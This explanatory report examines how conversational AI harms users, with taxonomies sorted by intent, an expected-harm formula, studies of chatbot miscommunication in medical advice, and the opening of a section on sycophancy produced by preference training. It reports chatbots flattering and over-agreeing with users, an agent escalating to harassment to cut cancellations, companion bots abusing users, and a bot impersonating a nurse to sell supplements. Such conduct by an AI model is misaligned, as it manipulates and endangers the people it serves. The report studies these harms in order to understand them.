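# Categories of harm from AI systems with advanced human-communication abilities

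## What communicative ability is and how its harms are sorted

Communicative AI is any AI system that affects people mainly through conversation, in text or speech. Examples include general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, companion apps such as Replika, customer-service bots, and synthetic voices used in telemarketing calls. These systems can harm people through the conversation itself, by affecting what they understand, feel, believe or decide. For example, a person might misread a reply and act on it, come to hold a false belief over some weeks, grow so attached to a product that she sees less of her friends, or send her savings to a convincing stranger.

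Communicative ability means the skills that make a system a good conversational partner. People use chatbots largely because of those skills, so developers cannot remove the harms by removing the ability. It is also not obvious in advance whether a more able system will do more harm or less, because that depends a good deal on the kind of harm.

### Language models, chatbots and preference training

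A large language model is a computer program that predicts how a text is likely to continue, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, slightly adjusting its billions of internal numbers each time a prediction is wrong. To write longer passages, the program adds each prediction to the text and then predicts what comes next.

A chatbot is an interface through which a person holds a dialogue with a machine. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) distinguishes chatbots from language models, since a language model can work without conversation, and a chatbot can run on hand-written rules or stored replies. ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist with simple scripted responses, was a chatbot without a language model. The products that people now call AI chatbots combine the two. The paper also includes a grid that marks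 how strongly each of five classes of AI system is linked to each type of harm. Chatbots built on language models are the only class with a strong link to every type, though the marks are coarse and don't show how often harm occurs.

A model that has completed only the first stage of training is poor at conversation. It may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common in the text it was trained on. Developers correct this with preference training, in which people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, many thousands of times. Because human judgement is slow and expensive, developers often train a second model to predict those picks, then adjust the chatbot so that answers with a high predicted score become more likely. After enough rounds, the chatbot stays on topic, is polite and mostly follows instructions.

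The problem is that raters score an answer by how much they like it when they read it. An answer can please a rater and be false, or please her and do her no good a month later. When the answer she likes differs from the one that would benefit her, training favours the one she likes, even if no one intends this. Companies can also train on signals from ordinary use, such as approving clicks or conversation length. Knox, Bradford and colleagues point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot (one that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support), explicitly optimised it for engagement.

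### The parts of communicative ability

Current chatbots converse very well. *The benefits and dangers of anthropomorphic conversational agents* (Peter, Riemer and West, 2025) cites a growing body of research finding that recent language models often outdo people at writing persuasively and empathetically and at inferring a person's traits from text, without any true empathy or social understanding. It helps to consider the parts of this ability separately because they affect a listener in different ways.

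Fluency means producing clear, well-organised prose on almost any subject. People often treat polish as a sign of competence so, for example, they assume that someone who explains kidney function smoothly has probably studied it. A language model can write a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, which makes polish an unreliable sign of its competence. Tailoring means fitting content and wording to a particular person. A tailored explanation starts from what the listener already knows, and a tailored sales pitch might start from her fears. Knox and colleagues suggest that a companion's ability to adapt to a user's personality and tastes may increase its influence over the user's behaviour.

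Emotional responsiveness is the ability to recognize a user's mood and respond to it. It can lead people to disclose things they would never write on a form, and it keeps them talking. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, hold that fluent and apparently empathic replies lead users to treat chatbots as more than tools. A persona, meaning a steady name, manner and apparent character, gives users someone in particular to trust, and to miss when the company changes the product. It can also make a clumsy reply hurt more. Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery argue in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* (2024) that a tactless remark is more likely to upset a user if it comes from an agent that has been acting as a friend or therapist.

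Voice adds tone and timing, and it makes the system usable by people who have difficulty reading or typing. Memory carries details from one conversation into the next, so a user doesn't have to explain her condition every time. It also accumulates sensitive facts that a later reply can ignore, which feels callous, or exploit. A chatbot drafts in seconds what might take a person an hour, and one service can hold a vast number of conversations at once. Within a single conversation, speed can be measured as throughput, the rate at which a speaker produces written content. A system with high throughput can answer every objection at length while a human opponent is still typing.

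These skills act on people's existing disposition to treat machines socially. Alberts and colleagues summarise research known as "Computers Are Social Actors", which found that people apply human norms even to machines with barely any human features. In one early study, people tended to rate a computer's performance higher in its presence than in its absence, much as they might spare a colleague's feelings. More human-like cues strengthen the tendency. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) traces such cues to training data as well as to deliberate design choices. Commercial development has mostly added more of them. In *Evidence shows AI systems are already too much like humans*, an article for the University of Sydney, Peter, West and Riemer (2025) cite ChatGPT's adjustable personality, follow-up questions and voice mode.

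### Four categories in order of intent

This report orders the harms by how far anyone intended them. Accidental miscommunication is harm caused by a person and a system failing to understand each other, which nobody intends or gains from. An unintended psychological effect is a harmful change in a user's beliefs, judgement, mood or attachments that nobody intended, though the system may have understood the user perfectly well. Incentive-driven manipulation is manipulative behaviour (roughly, influence that bypasses a person's capacity to reason) that a training signal or business goal rewards, though nobody ordered the particular act. Deliberate exploitation occurs when whoever directs the system knowingly uses communicative AI to gain at a person's expense. The categories come from published taxonomies, but the order is this report's own, chosen for convenience.

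The outcome alone reveals little, as an invented case shows. A seventy-year-old woman with heart failure stops taking her diuretic after talking to a chatbot.

Perhaps she asked whether she could skip her "water tablet", an everyday British name for a diuretic. The chatbot replied about electrolyte tablets, which dissolve in water, and assured her that skipping one was harmless. Neither side noticed the mix-up, so the harm is classed as accidental miscommunication.

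Or perhaps there was no confusion about the drug. She had complained for weeks that it made her tired and disturbed her sleep, and each time the system replied warmly and agreed that she knew her own body best. Each reply looks defensible on its own, but over a month she became convinced that her doctor was wrong. That would be an unintended psychological effect.

In a third version, the chatbot belongs to a wellness subscription, and the company trains it to increase renewals. Users who distrust their doctors renew more often, so over many rounds of training the chatbot gives more replies that feed this distrust. Eventually she reads daily messages hinting that the surgery never listens and the app always does. This is incentive-driven manipulation, since no employee wrote or approved the messages. In the last version, a supplement seller gives a chatbot a nurse's name and instructs it to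 persuade customers to replace their prescriptions with his capsules, which is deliberate exploitation.

In each case, her pharmacist sees an uncollected prescription, but the remedies hardly overlap. A clarifying question would have prevented the mix-up over the tablets. The subscription company would have to change what it rewards. The supplement seller doesn't want to prevent the harm, so someone else has to stop him.

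The month of sympathetic replies and the wellness subscription are more alike than the definitions suggest. Preference training may have produced the warm agreement, in which case it rewarded the kind of replies that misled her. The distinction then depends on whether the replies were manipulative or merely agreeable, and people will disagree about that.

### How published taxonomies sort the same harms

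The broadest collection comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, extracted 1,725 risks from 74 existing taxonomies and frameworks, having noticed that researchers use terms inconsistently. They classify risks by cause and by effect. The classification by cause records whether a human or an AI system caused the risk, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after release. The project's public site, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, defines an intentional risk as one due to "an expected outcome from pursuing a goal", and an unintentional one as due to an unexpected outcome. A third category holds risks whose intent is unclear. Conversational harms fall into several categories in the classification by effect. Overreliance (accepting a system's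 output when it is wrong) is listed under human-computer interaction, false information under misinformation, and fraud and targeted manipulation under malicious actors.

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) identified six mechanisms from incidents rather than from other people's lists. Hoffmann studied more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit record that depends on journalism, then checked the mechanisms by categorising a random set of 200 incidents. Three of the mechanisms are intentional: harm by design, misuse of a system against its developer's wishes, and attacks on AI systems. The other three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and integration harm, which occurs when a system works as it should but in a setting that does not suit it. The confusion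 over the water tablet would be an AI failure. The supplement seller's bot would be misuse if he repurposed somebody else's model and harm by design if he built his own, but an outsider often cannot tell which is the case.

Other researchers leave intent aside and sort by what the chatbot does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of Replika had posted on Reddit between 2017 and 2023. Two researchers coded 2,000 of them by hand, and the language model GPT-4o labelled the rest. Among the excerpts with harmful behaviour, the shares were:

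| Harmful behaviour by the chatbot | Share of harmful instances |
|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% |
| Relational transgression (disregard, control, manipulation, infidelity) | 25.9% |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 18.7% |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% |
| Privacy violations | 4.1% |

These percentages describe only the conversations that users chose to post as screenshots, mostly with models that are now old. The automated labels may also slightly overcount harm. The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 excerpts (22.7%), compared with 29.3% for the whole collection.

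Zhang and colleagues also sort harms by the chatbot's role, which depends on who started the harmful exchange and how directly the chatbot took part. A perpetrator starts the exchange and commits the harm itself, for instance by insulting the user. An instigator brings up something harmful and encourages or normalises it. If the user starts the exchange, a chatbot that joins in or helps is a facilitator, and one that only approves or fails to object is an enabler.

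Two further taxonomies start from the user. Chandra, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *From Lived Experience to Insight*, surveyed 283 people with lived experience of mental health problems and sorted their accounts into 19 AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 contexts. They recruited people who had already had a bad experience, so the survey cannot show how common such experiences are, but it does show how items on the three lists are connected. In vignettes assembled from the responses, one user loses trust in the system after a harmful suggestion, while another, who is struggling with her body image, comes to physical harm after the same kind of suggestion. Different behaviours can also have the same impact. A refusal to help and an overbearing attempt to persuade both leave people feeling that the system has flattened their individuality.

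Markham, Remfry and colleagues, in *A broad taxonomy of AI chatbot harms caused to individual users*, reviewed academic and press sources from 2024 and 2025 and identified 11 groups of harm. Four concern a chatbot's output: falsehoods, sexual material, bias against demographic groups, and increasingly uniform language. Two concern the loss of users' private data and money. The other five are emotional manipulation, addiction or excessive dependence, weaker critical thinking, strain on relationships with real people, and physical or psychological harm.

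The list is broad, but it mixes ways of causing harm (emotional manipulation) with results (physical or psychological harm). A single event can therefore fit several categories, and the case of the woman who stopped taking her diuretic could easily fit three.

Sources disagree most sharply about harm that an incentive produces. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes an AI agent instructed to reduce the number of customers who cancel. Guilt-laden follow-up messages lower cancellations, and the agent escalates to harassment. The paper classifies this as unintentional because the operator meant no harm. Hoffmann's rule would usually give the same result. Hoffmann grants that intent is a spectrum, with negligence and reckless disregard in the middle, but classifies edge cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary, since outsiders rarely see how a company reached its decisions.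 Under the MIT definition, the harm could count as intentional, because the definition seems to require only that the outcome be expected, and a company that carries on after seeing figures linking guilt to retention expects it. Zhang and colleagues count emotional blackmail and pressure to buy in-app goods as manipulation regardless of intent, and Chandra and colleagues also include excessive agreement and flattery. A separate category for incentive-driven manipulation at least keeps such cases from being classified as unintentional and mistaken for bugs.

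Sorting harms by intent also has drawbacks. It focuses on the people behind the system rather than the user, whose circumstances may determine whether a remark is a nuisance or a disaster. It also overlooks the user's part in the exchange. In the Replika data, one user spoke of wanting to drink excessively and the chatbot replied that it would be a pleasure to help. The developer's intentions do little to explain that exchange. Intent and harmful content can also occur without each other, so *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) labels them separately. A malicious request that the model refuses shows intent without harmful content, while a benign request can still produce harmful material.

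Several of these schemes, whether or not they sort by intent, can miss harms that develop slowly. Hoffmann excludes the effects of AI companions on human relationships because these effects rarely appear as individual incidents. *Safety Nudges* (2026) covers only concerns that an auditor can find in a single chat transcript. Both might well miss the case of the woman whose doubts hardened over a month.

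### Counting expected harm

Categories give no sense of size. Chandra and colleagues start from a definition by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, on which risk is a function of how bad an outcome would be and how likely it is. For conversations it is useful to split the likelihood further:

expected harm = N × q × (1 − c) × s

N is the number of exposures, such as conversations, and q is the chance that any one of them goes wrong. c is the chance that someone or something catches the problem in time, and s is the average severity of the problems not caught in time.

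Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day and 1 in 10,000 goes wrong. That makes 10,000 bad conversations a day, yet a tester who read a random thousand transcripts would have about a 90% chance of finding none. If users, relatives, pharmacists and automated filters together catch nine in ten, 1,000 still get through each day. Most of those might waste someone's afternoon, while a few might put someone in hospital. An average would obscure this difference, so when severity varies widely it is better to do the calculation separately for minor and serious cases.

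For harms that build up slowly, users or relationships make a better unit for N than conversations, because these harms can occur without any single conversation going wrong. Severity needs a baseline. Knox and colleagues count a person as harmed by an AI companion if she is worse off than she would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. If the woman with the diuretic would have stopped taking it anyway after reading an internet forum, she is little worse off than she would have been without the chatbot, but she may be much worse off than she would have been with a more careful one.

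Better communicative ability can push the four factors in opposite directions. Alberts and colleagues observe that users are more likely to believe an agent that is right 99% of the time than one that is right less often, and this presumably holds even when it is wrong. Suppose an upgrade halves q to 1 in 20,000, but users trust the service more and check it less, so c falls from 90% to 80%. A fifth of the 5,000 bad conversations a day now get through, so the total is still 1,000. If the upgrade also doubles the number of conversations, the total rises to 2,000, even though each conversation is less likely to go wrong than before.

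These figures are made up, and the real ones could favour the upgrade. Hoffmann found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities, as many of the recorded incidents involved simple single-purpose systems. This is evidence against assuming that more capable systems must do more damage. It is weaker evidence about conversation, because the study leaves out overreliance in education and the effects of AI companions, which are among the harms that communicative ability seems most likely to increase.

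The direction can also differ between categories. A chatbot that remembers the woman's list of medicines is less likely to confuse a diuretic with a sports drink, which lowers q for accidental miscommunication. The same memory may deepen her attachment to the chatbot, which would make the loss more severe if the company shuts the product down. If the supplement seller has access to that memory, he can use her doctor's name and the side effects that bother her most, so his pitch is more likely to succeed and she is less likely to see through it.

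## Accidental miscommunication between people and chatbots

Most misunderstandings in conversation do no harm, because someone notices them. They become dangerous when several small failures occur together. The user leaves out something important, and the chatbot makes an assumption instead of asking. Its answer sounds more certain than it should. The user then misreads the answer or acts on the wrong part of it, and nobody corrects the mistake. The mix-up over the "water tablet" followed this pattern.

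A real case may have gone the same way. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, describes a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet and read in ChatGPT that bromide could replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, then arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre (the reference range's upper limit is 7.3), and he spent three weeks in hospital. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, so the reply might have been accurate about those uses but disastrous as dietary advice. Without the conversation, it is hard to tell whether he didn't mention eating or the chatbot ignored it.

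*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) infers from the dates that the man used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now old models. When Illingworth asked four chatbots the man's question in 2026, none repeated the mistake, although he thought their answers left out important things. A user is less likely to notice an omission than a bizarre suggestion.

### Grounding, and how rarely chatbots do it

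Grounding is how two speakers establish that they have understood each other well enough to go on. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises Clark and Brennan's standard account from 1991. One person says something, and the other gives evidence of having understood, perhaps with an "uh-huh" or a relevant reply. If the evidence is missing or odd, one of them asks for clarification or rephrases. They move on once their understanding is good enough for their purpose, so ordering a coffee takes less grounding than agreeing on a dose.

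The same account holds that people try to minimise their joint effort. It is often easier to say something rough and let the listener ask questions than to compose a perfect message. A patient may reasonably tell her doctor only that she has a bad headache, because she expects the doctor to ask for the details. If she types the same words to a system that seldom asks questions, those details stay missing.

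Chatbots have seldom asked users to clarify what they mean. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß, 2025) cites a 2024 comparison by Shaikh and colleagues, in which language models were 77.5% less likely than people to include grounding acts, which help establish shared understanding, and often presumed that understanding instead. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations with OpenAI models, from the public collection WildChat, and with Microsoft's Bing Chat, using a language model to label the purpose of each turn. Users asked for clarification in 6% of their turns, compared with 2% for the chatbots. Users also asked about 16 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbots did.

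The clarification figures are weaker evidence than they look, because they compare users with assistants, who have different jobs in a conversation. Shaikh and colleagues also analysed MultiWOZ, a set of dialogues in which a person plays the assistant, and those human assistants also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. The more telling difference is that users had to correct chatbots in 18% of their turns and human assistants in 3%. Even this comparison is rough, since the two sets of conversations involve different tasks.

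The chatbots tended to say more instead of asking clarifying questions. In 45% of their turns, they gave more than the user had reasonably requested, compared with 5% for people playing the assistant. A long answer that covers several readings of a question can avoid a round of clarification, but it leaves the user to work out which part applies to her, and she may be the person least able to do that.

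Miscommunication early in a conversation tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of opening turns showed signs that the user was correcting or restating something, compared with 30% of turns that followed another such turn. Part of this increase may come from harder requests, which would cause trouble throughout a conversation whether or not one failure led to the next.

Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests, to test models directly. Some requests are clear enough to answer immediately, while others call for a question first. For example, "I need to remove a heart" could refer to surgery, a drawing or a social media reaction. Models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They handled 96% of the clear requests properly but took the appropriate initiative on 2% of the rest.

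This looks more like a habit than an inability. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reached 54% when a separate program predicted which requests would cause trouble and added an instruction to ask. The test was generous, because a closely related program had selected the requests. Shaikh and colleagues suggest that training models mainly to follow instructions encourages them to proceed without asking, and they note a common criticism that the scoring models used in preference training give longer replies higher scores. Developers can change both, and newer assistants ask more questions.

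Sometimes a question contains a false assumption. If someone asks how old the king of France is, a helpful listener points out that France has no king. Lachenmaier and colleagues tested whether three models would make this kind of correction by asking about the positions of German political parties, first directly and then in questions that assumed a party held a position it didn't. The far-right AfD supports permanent border controls, but when asked whether voters resented the party's opposition to them, Llama 3 replied that many seemed angry about it. The models had significant difficulty rejecting false premises, a failure that overlaps with sycophancy when a model accepts a premise in order to agree with the user.

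### How medical knowledge gets lost in conversation

The best measurement of these losses comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could plausibly explain the symptoms. In one scenario, a young man develops a severe headache after a night out, and in another, a new mother feels constantly breathless and exhausted (University of Oxford, 2026).

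The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge. Everyone had to say what the patient should do and which conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% and 44.2% of cases, respectively. The control group did no worse at choosing a course of action. Chatbot users would have done better at naming conditions without the chatbots, since the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one. If a third of the chatbot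 users named one, that ratio would put the control group at about 47%.

The results for GPT-4o help show where communication failed. When given the scenario directly, GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases. In conversation with participants, it mentioned one in 65.7% of cases, and fewer than 34.5% of participants included one in their final answer. The rate therefore fell by about 29 percentage points between the scenario and the chatbot's replies, and by at least 31 more between the replies and the user's answer. These two drops can't be separated perfectly, because some users may have asked only what to do, and others may have known a relevant condition without help. But even if the chatbot had drawn out every symptom, a large part of the problem would have remained.

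To understand the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user added more symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some people asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the chatbot was likely to discuss. One user seems to have deliberately withheld symptoms to check the chatbot's suggestions against them. Doctors expect patients not to know which details matter, so they interview them.

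The chatbots also made mistakes. In two replies they focused on an irrelevant term, in one case "Saudi Arabia". In another, a chatbot recommended that a user in Britain call both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency line. Small changes in a user's wording could reverse the advice. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain. The chatbot correctly told the one who wrote of the "worst headache ever" to go to hospital, but it told the other, who called the headache "terrible", to lie down in a darkened room. A doctor who heard "terrible" would probably have asked how the headache compared with earlier ones.

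The second loss came from the form of the answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. They would have done nearly as well by picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Over-long answers do harm here because they list the right diagnosis beside wrong ones without indicating which to keep.

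Ordinary testing would have missed most of this. Bean and colleagues also tested the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. They then replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more than real people did, and their scores on particular scenarios were unrelated to real people's scores. A simulated patient presumably passes on the information in its instructions and reads the whole reply. A developer relying on either test could release a chatbot with a serious communication problem without knowing it.

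These percentages may not carry over directly to real patients using today's chatbots. Participants were acting out somebody else's illness, and they might have described their own symptoms better or worse. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models are old. In CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, an OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's internal data and said current models answer health questions significantly better. But a family doctor who worked on the trial writes in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain.

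OpenAI is very likely right about the answers, but the models in the trial already had the right answers nearly 95% of the time. It is not yet known whether newer models are better at getting information from users and conveying information back to them. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will help real users. Chatbots that ask more questions should get more of the relevant information from users. Conveying information back also requires shorter answers that commit to a recommendation, and those would be worse for the user whenever the recommendation is wrong. Repeating the trial with models from 2026 would provide much better evidence than either side's assurances.

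### Confident wording and overreliance

Users who can't assess the content of a chatbot's answer may judge it by its tone. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to explain their choices, one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Confidence would be a sensible guide if confident answers were nearly always right.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often language models are wrong when they sound confident. They gave GPT-4o and two Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include a phrase expressing how sure they were. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly confident answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. The smaller model's confident phrases were almost useless for telling whether its answers were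 right.

They then tested how people respond to such phrases. For each of three languages, they recruited 45 people who spoke both it and English and showed them difficult geography questions, each with the opening words of a chatbot's reply. Participants chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. Across languages they relied on strongly confident wording about 65% of the time. Multiplying this reliance rate by the error rate gives the chance that a person relies on a wrong answer when the wording is confident. For GPT-4o the results were:

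| Language | Confident answers that were wrong | Confident answers people relied on | Estimated overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese, where about 59% of its expressions of confidence were weak ones, such as "I think". But hedging is so common in Japanese that a hedge gives less warning, and the same bilingual people relied on hedged answers more often in Japanese than in English. A developer who tuned a chatbot's caution on English speakers could easily misjudge its effect on Japanese speakers.

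These estimates combine error rates on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, and people may well rely on a chatbot less when the question concerns their own health. The Japanese figure also applies only to confidently worded answers, which were less common in Japanese, so it does not show that Japanese speakers accept more wrong answers overall. On the other hand, the experiment forced the models to state their confidence, which they rarely do unprompted. People relied even more on plain statements without any expression of confidence, and most everyday answers are of this kind, so removing the word "definitely" would do little to reduce reliance on wrong answers.

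### Checking, repair and warnings

Users who miss an error during a conversation with a chatbot can still catch it later by using a search engine or asking a relative or pharmacist. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 people about where they looked for health information online. Of the 63 who used chatbots, 12 had cross-checked what they read and 30 had followed the advice. Both proportions were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. The figures are imprecise because so few respondents used chatbots, but some users may have protected themselves from errors by ignoring the advice rather than checking it.

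People may also make less effort to correct a misunderstanding with a machine. Poelitz and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie, in which people were less likely to correct misunderstandings when they believed they were talking to an AI system. More human-like design made people more willing to correct them. The study is much older than current chatbots, but if this still holds, a warmer and more natural chatbot has a safety advantage when misunderstandings need correcting. Some of the users in Bean and colleagues' trial steered the conversation away from the chatbot's mistakes, so people without medical training can do this. They must first suspect that something is wrong, though, and a passenger who trusted Air Canada's chatbot on refunds suspected nothing before the dispute that ended in a ruling against the airline.

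Companies mostly rely on a line of small print telling users that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this disclaimer with a series of cards describing particular risks, in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. Most participants read the cards, each of which gave an example conversation and explained what was wrong with it, and had to rate the importance of every card. The rest saw only the disclaimer. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations with a chatbot and answered questions about trust.

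The cards reduced trust in chatbots for health information from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks, and explaining how language models work had no clear additional effect. But the cards didn't make participants more confident about when to rely on a chatbot. Their confidence was slightly lower, at 3.85 compared with 3.97, a difference small enough to be chance. The cards increased confidence among people who already knew more about AI and reduced it among people who don't much enjoy analytical thinking.

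A warning of this kind seems to make people worry without explaining what they should worry about. Lower trust could lead someone to ignore good advice as well as bad, and because the experiment measured attitudes, we can't tell from it whether anyone would have caught more errors. Every group also saw a disclaimer, so the effect of the usual small print is unknown. One line at the bottom of the screen probably has no more effect than a set of cards that people had to read and rate.

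### Clarifying questions and the checking they discourage

The obvious remedy for a chatbot that assumes too much is to have it ask clarifying questions, and assistants increasingly do. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) tested how answering such questions affects people. Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip to New York. Each decision came with three firm requirements, which stayed on the screen throughout. Half the participants received a recommendation straight away, while the other half first answered two questions about their preferences.

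The researchers had prepared all the recommendations in advance. Each participant saw one that met every requirement and two that broke a single requirement. In one decision, a participant needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant asked whether she would rather install it herself or have someone do it. If she chose to do it herself, a faulty answer would recommend a suitable lock that took two weeks to arrive.

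| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Felt that the assistant understood what mattered to them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Named the fault when there was one | 38% | 30% |

All the differences except the last were statistically significant. People who answered questions were also more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, though their general trust in the assistant didn't change measurably. Their extra acceptance was concentrated on matters the assistant had asked about. They accepted 60% of faulty answers when the fault lay in one of those matters, and 43% when it lay elsewhere.

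Grounding offers a natural explanation. In a conversation between people, a fitting reply to a question is good evidence of understanding, so both sides treat the matter as settled. In the smart lock example, the exchange settled only who would install the lock, but participants seem to have treated the delivery date as settled too. Zheng and colleagues point out that a simpler explanation also fits, which is that an answer reflecting a choice someone has just made may look right at a glance, whether or not the exchange made them feel understood. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, but the difference hardly matters to someone left without a lock.

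Participants distinguished correct answers from faulty ones about as well with clarifying questions as without them, but the questions made them more likely to accept both. The gap between acceptance of correct and faulty answers was 24 percentage points with questions and 22 without. In ordinary use, some of the extra acceptance would be justified, because a chatbot that asks sensible questions should give better answers. The experiment deliberately removed this benefit by fixing the number of faulty answers in advance, so it measured the harm of clarifying questions but not most of their value.

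Teaching a chatbot to ask questions can reduce its faulty answers but also make users less likely to catch them, so the net benefit depends on the size of both effects. If a chatbot gives faulty answers 20% of the time and users catch 40% of them, then 12% of all answers are faulty and uncaught (0.20 × 0.60). After the chatbot learns to ask questions, faulty answers might fall to 15%, but users who feel understood might catch only 20% of them, which again leaves 12% (0.15 × 0.80). The developer could truthfully report a quarter fewer errors, and users would be happier, but they would miss as many faulty answers as before.

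These numbers are invented, but the proportions are close to what Zheng and colleagues observed. Acceptance of faulty answers rose from 39% to 52%, an increase of a third. If accepting an answer unchanged counts as failing to catch the fault, clarifying questions would have to eliminate a quarter of all faulty answers to offset that increase. Under a stricter measure, which counts a fault as caught only if the participant named it, the uncaught share rose from 62% to 70%, so an 11% reduction in faulty answers would be enough. Good questions could plausibly achieve either reduction, especially for requests as vague as many of those in RIFTS. The stakes in the experiment were low, and people might check more carefully when the decision affects them.

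The faults were also easy to check for, since participants only had to compare the answer with a list beside it. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted a broken requirement and one spotted a factual error that contradicted the sources. Zheng and colleagues suggest that assistants could show which requirements they have checked, and could check their own answers more carefully on subjects they have asked the user about, where users are likely to check less. The second idea seems especially promising because it doesn't depend on the user's vigilance.

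For accidental miscommunication, better communicative ability mainly lowers q, the chance that a conversation goes wrong, but also tends to lower c, the chance that someone catches the error. It probably raises N as well, because people take more questions to a system that is pleasant to use. Zhou and colleagues cite a poll in which 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. The severity of an uncaught error, s, depends mostly on the subject, since the same misunderstanding that spoils a dinner booking can delay treatment for a brain haemorrhage. A chatbot can still reduce s a little by telling users which symptoms need urgent attention, as doctors routinely do. If it added this advice to a mistaken reassurance, the user with the "terrible" headache would have another chance to get to hospital.

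## Flattery and over-agreement, and their effect on beliefs and judgement

A chatbot that understands a user well can still mislead her by agreeing too readily. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. In the simplest cases, the chatbot agrees with a factual error, such as a user's claim that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, describe a broader version, social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms the user's actions, point of view or self-image. This can involve contradicting the user, as when she writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her.

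Social sycophancy is hard to test for because there is no reference answer to questions such as whether someone owes her sister an apology. The person receiving it also rarely sees it as an error.

### How preference training produces sycophancy

Preference training rewards a chatbot for answers that raters like, and people tend to like agreement. Training can turn even a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit of agreeing.

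The reward for an answer is its predicted score. Developers also penalise the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour, since it might otherwise drift into strange text that happens to score well. Let p₀(y) be the probability that the original model gives answer y, p(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log(p(y)/p₀(y))

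where both averages run over the trained model's answers, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The probabilities that achieve this have a simple form:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

The trained model's probability of giving an answer is proportional to the original model's probability times exp(reward/β). Training therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against another by exp((difference in rewards)/β).

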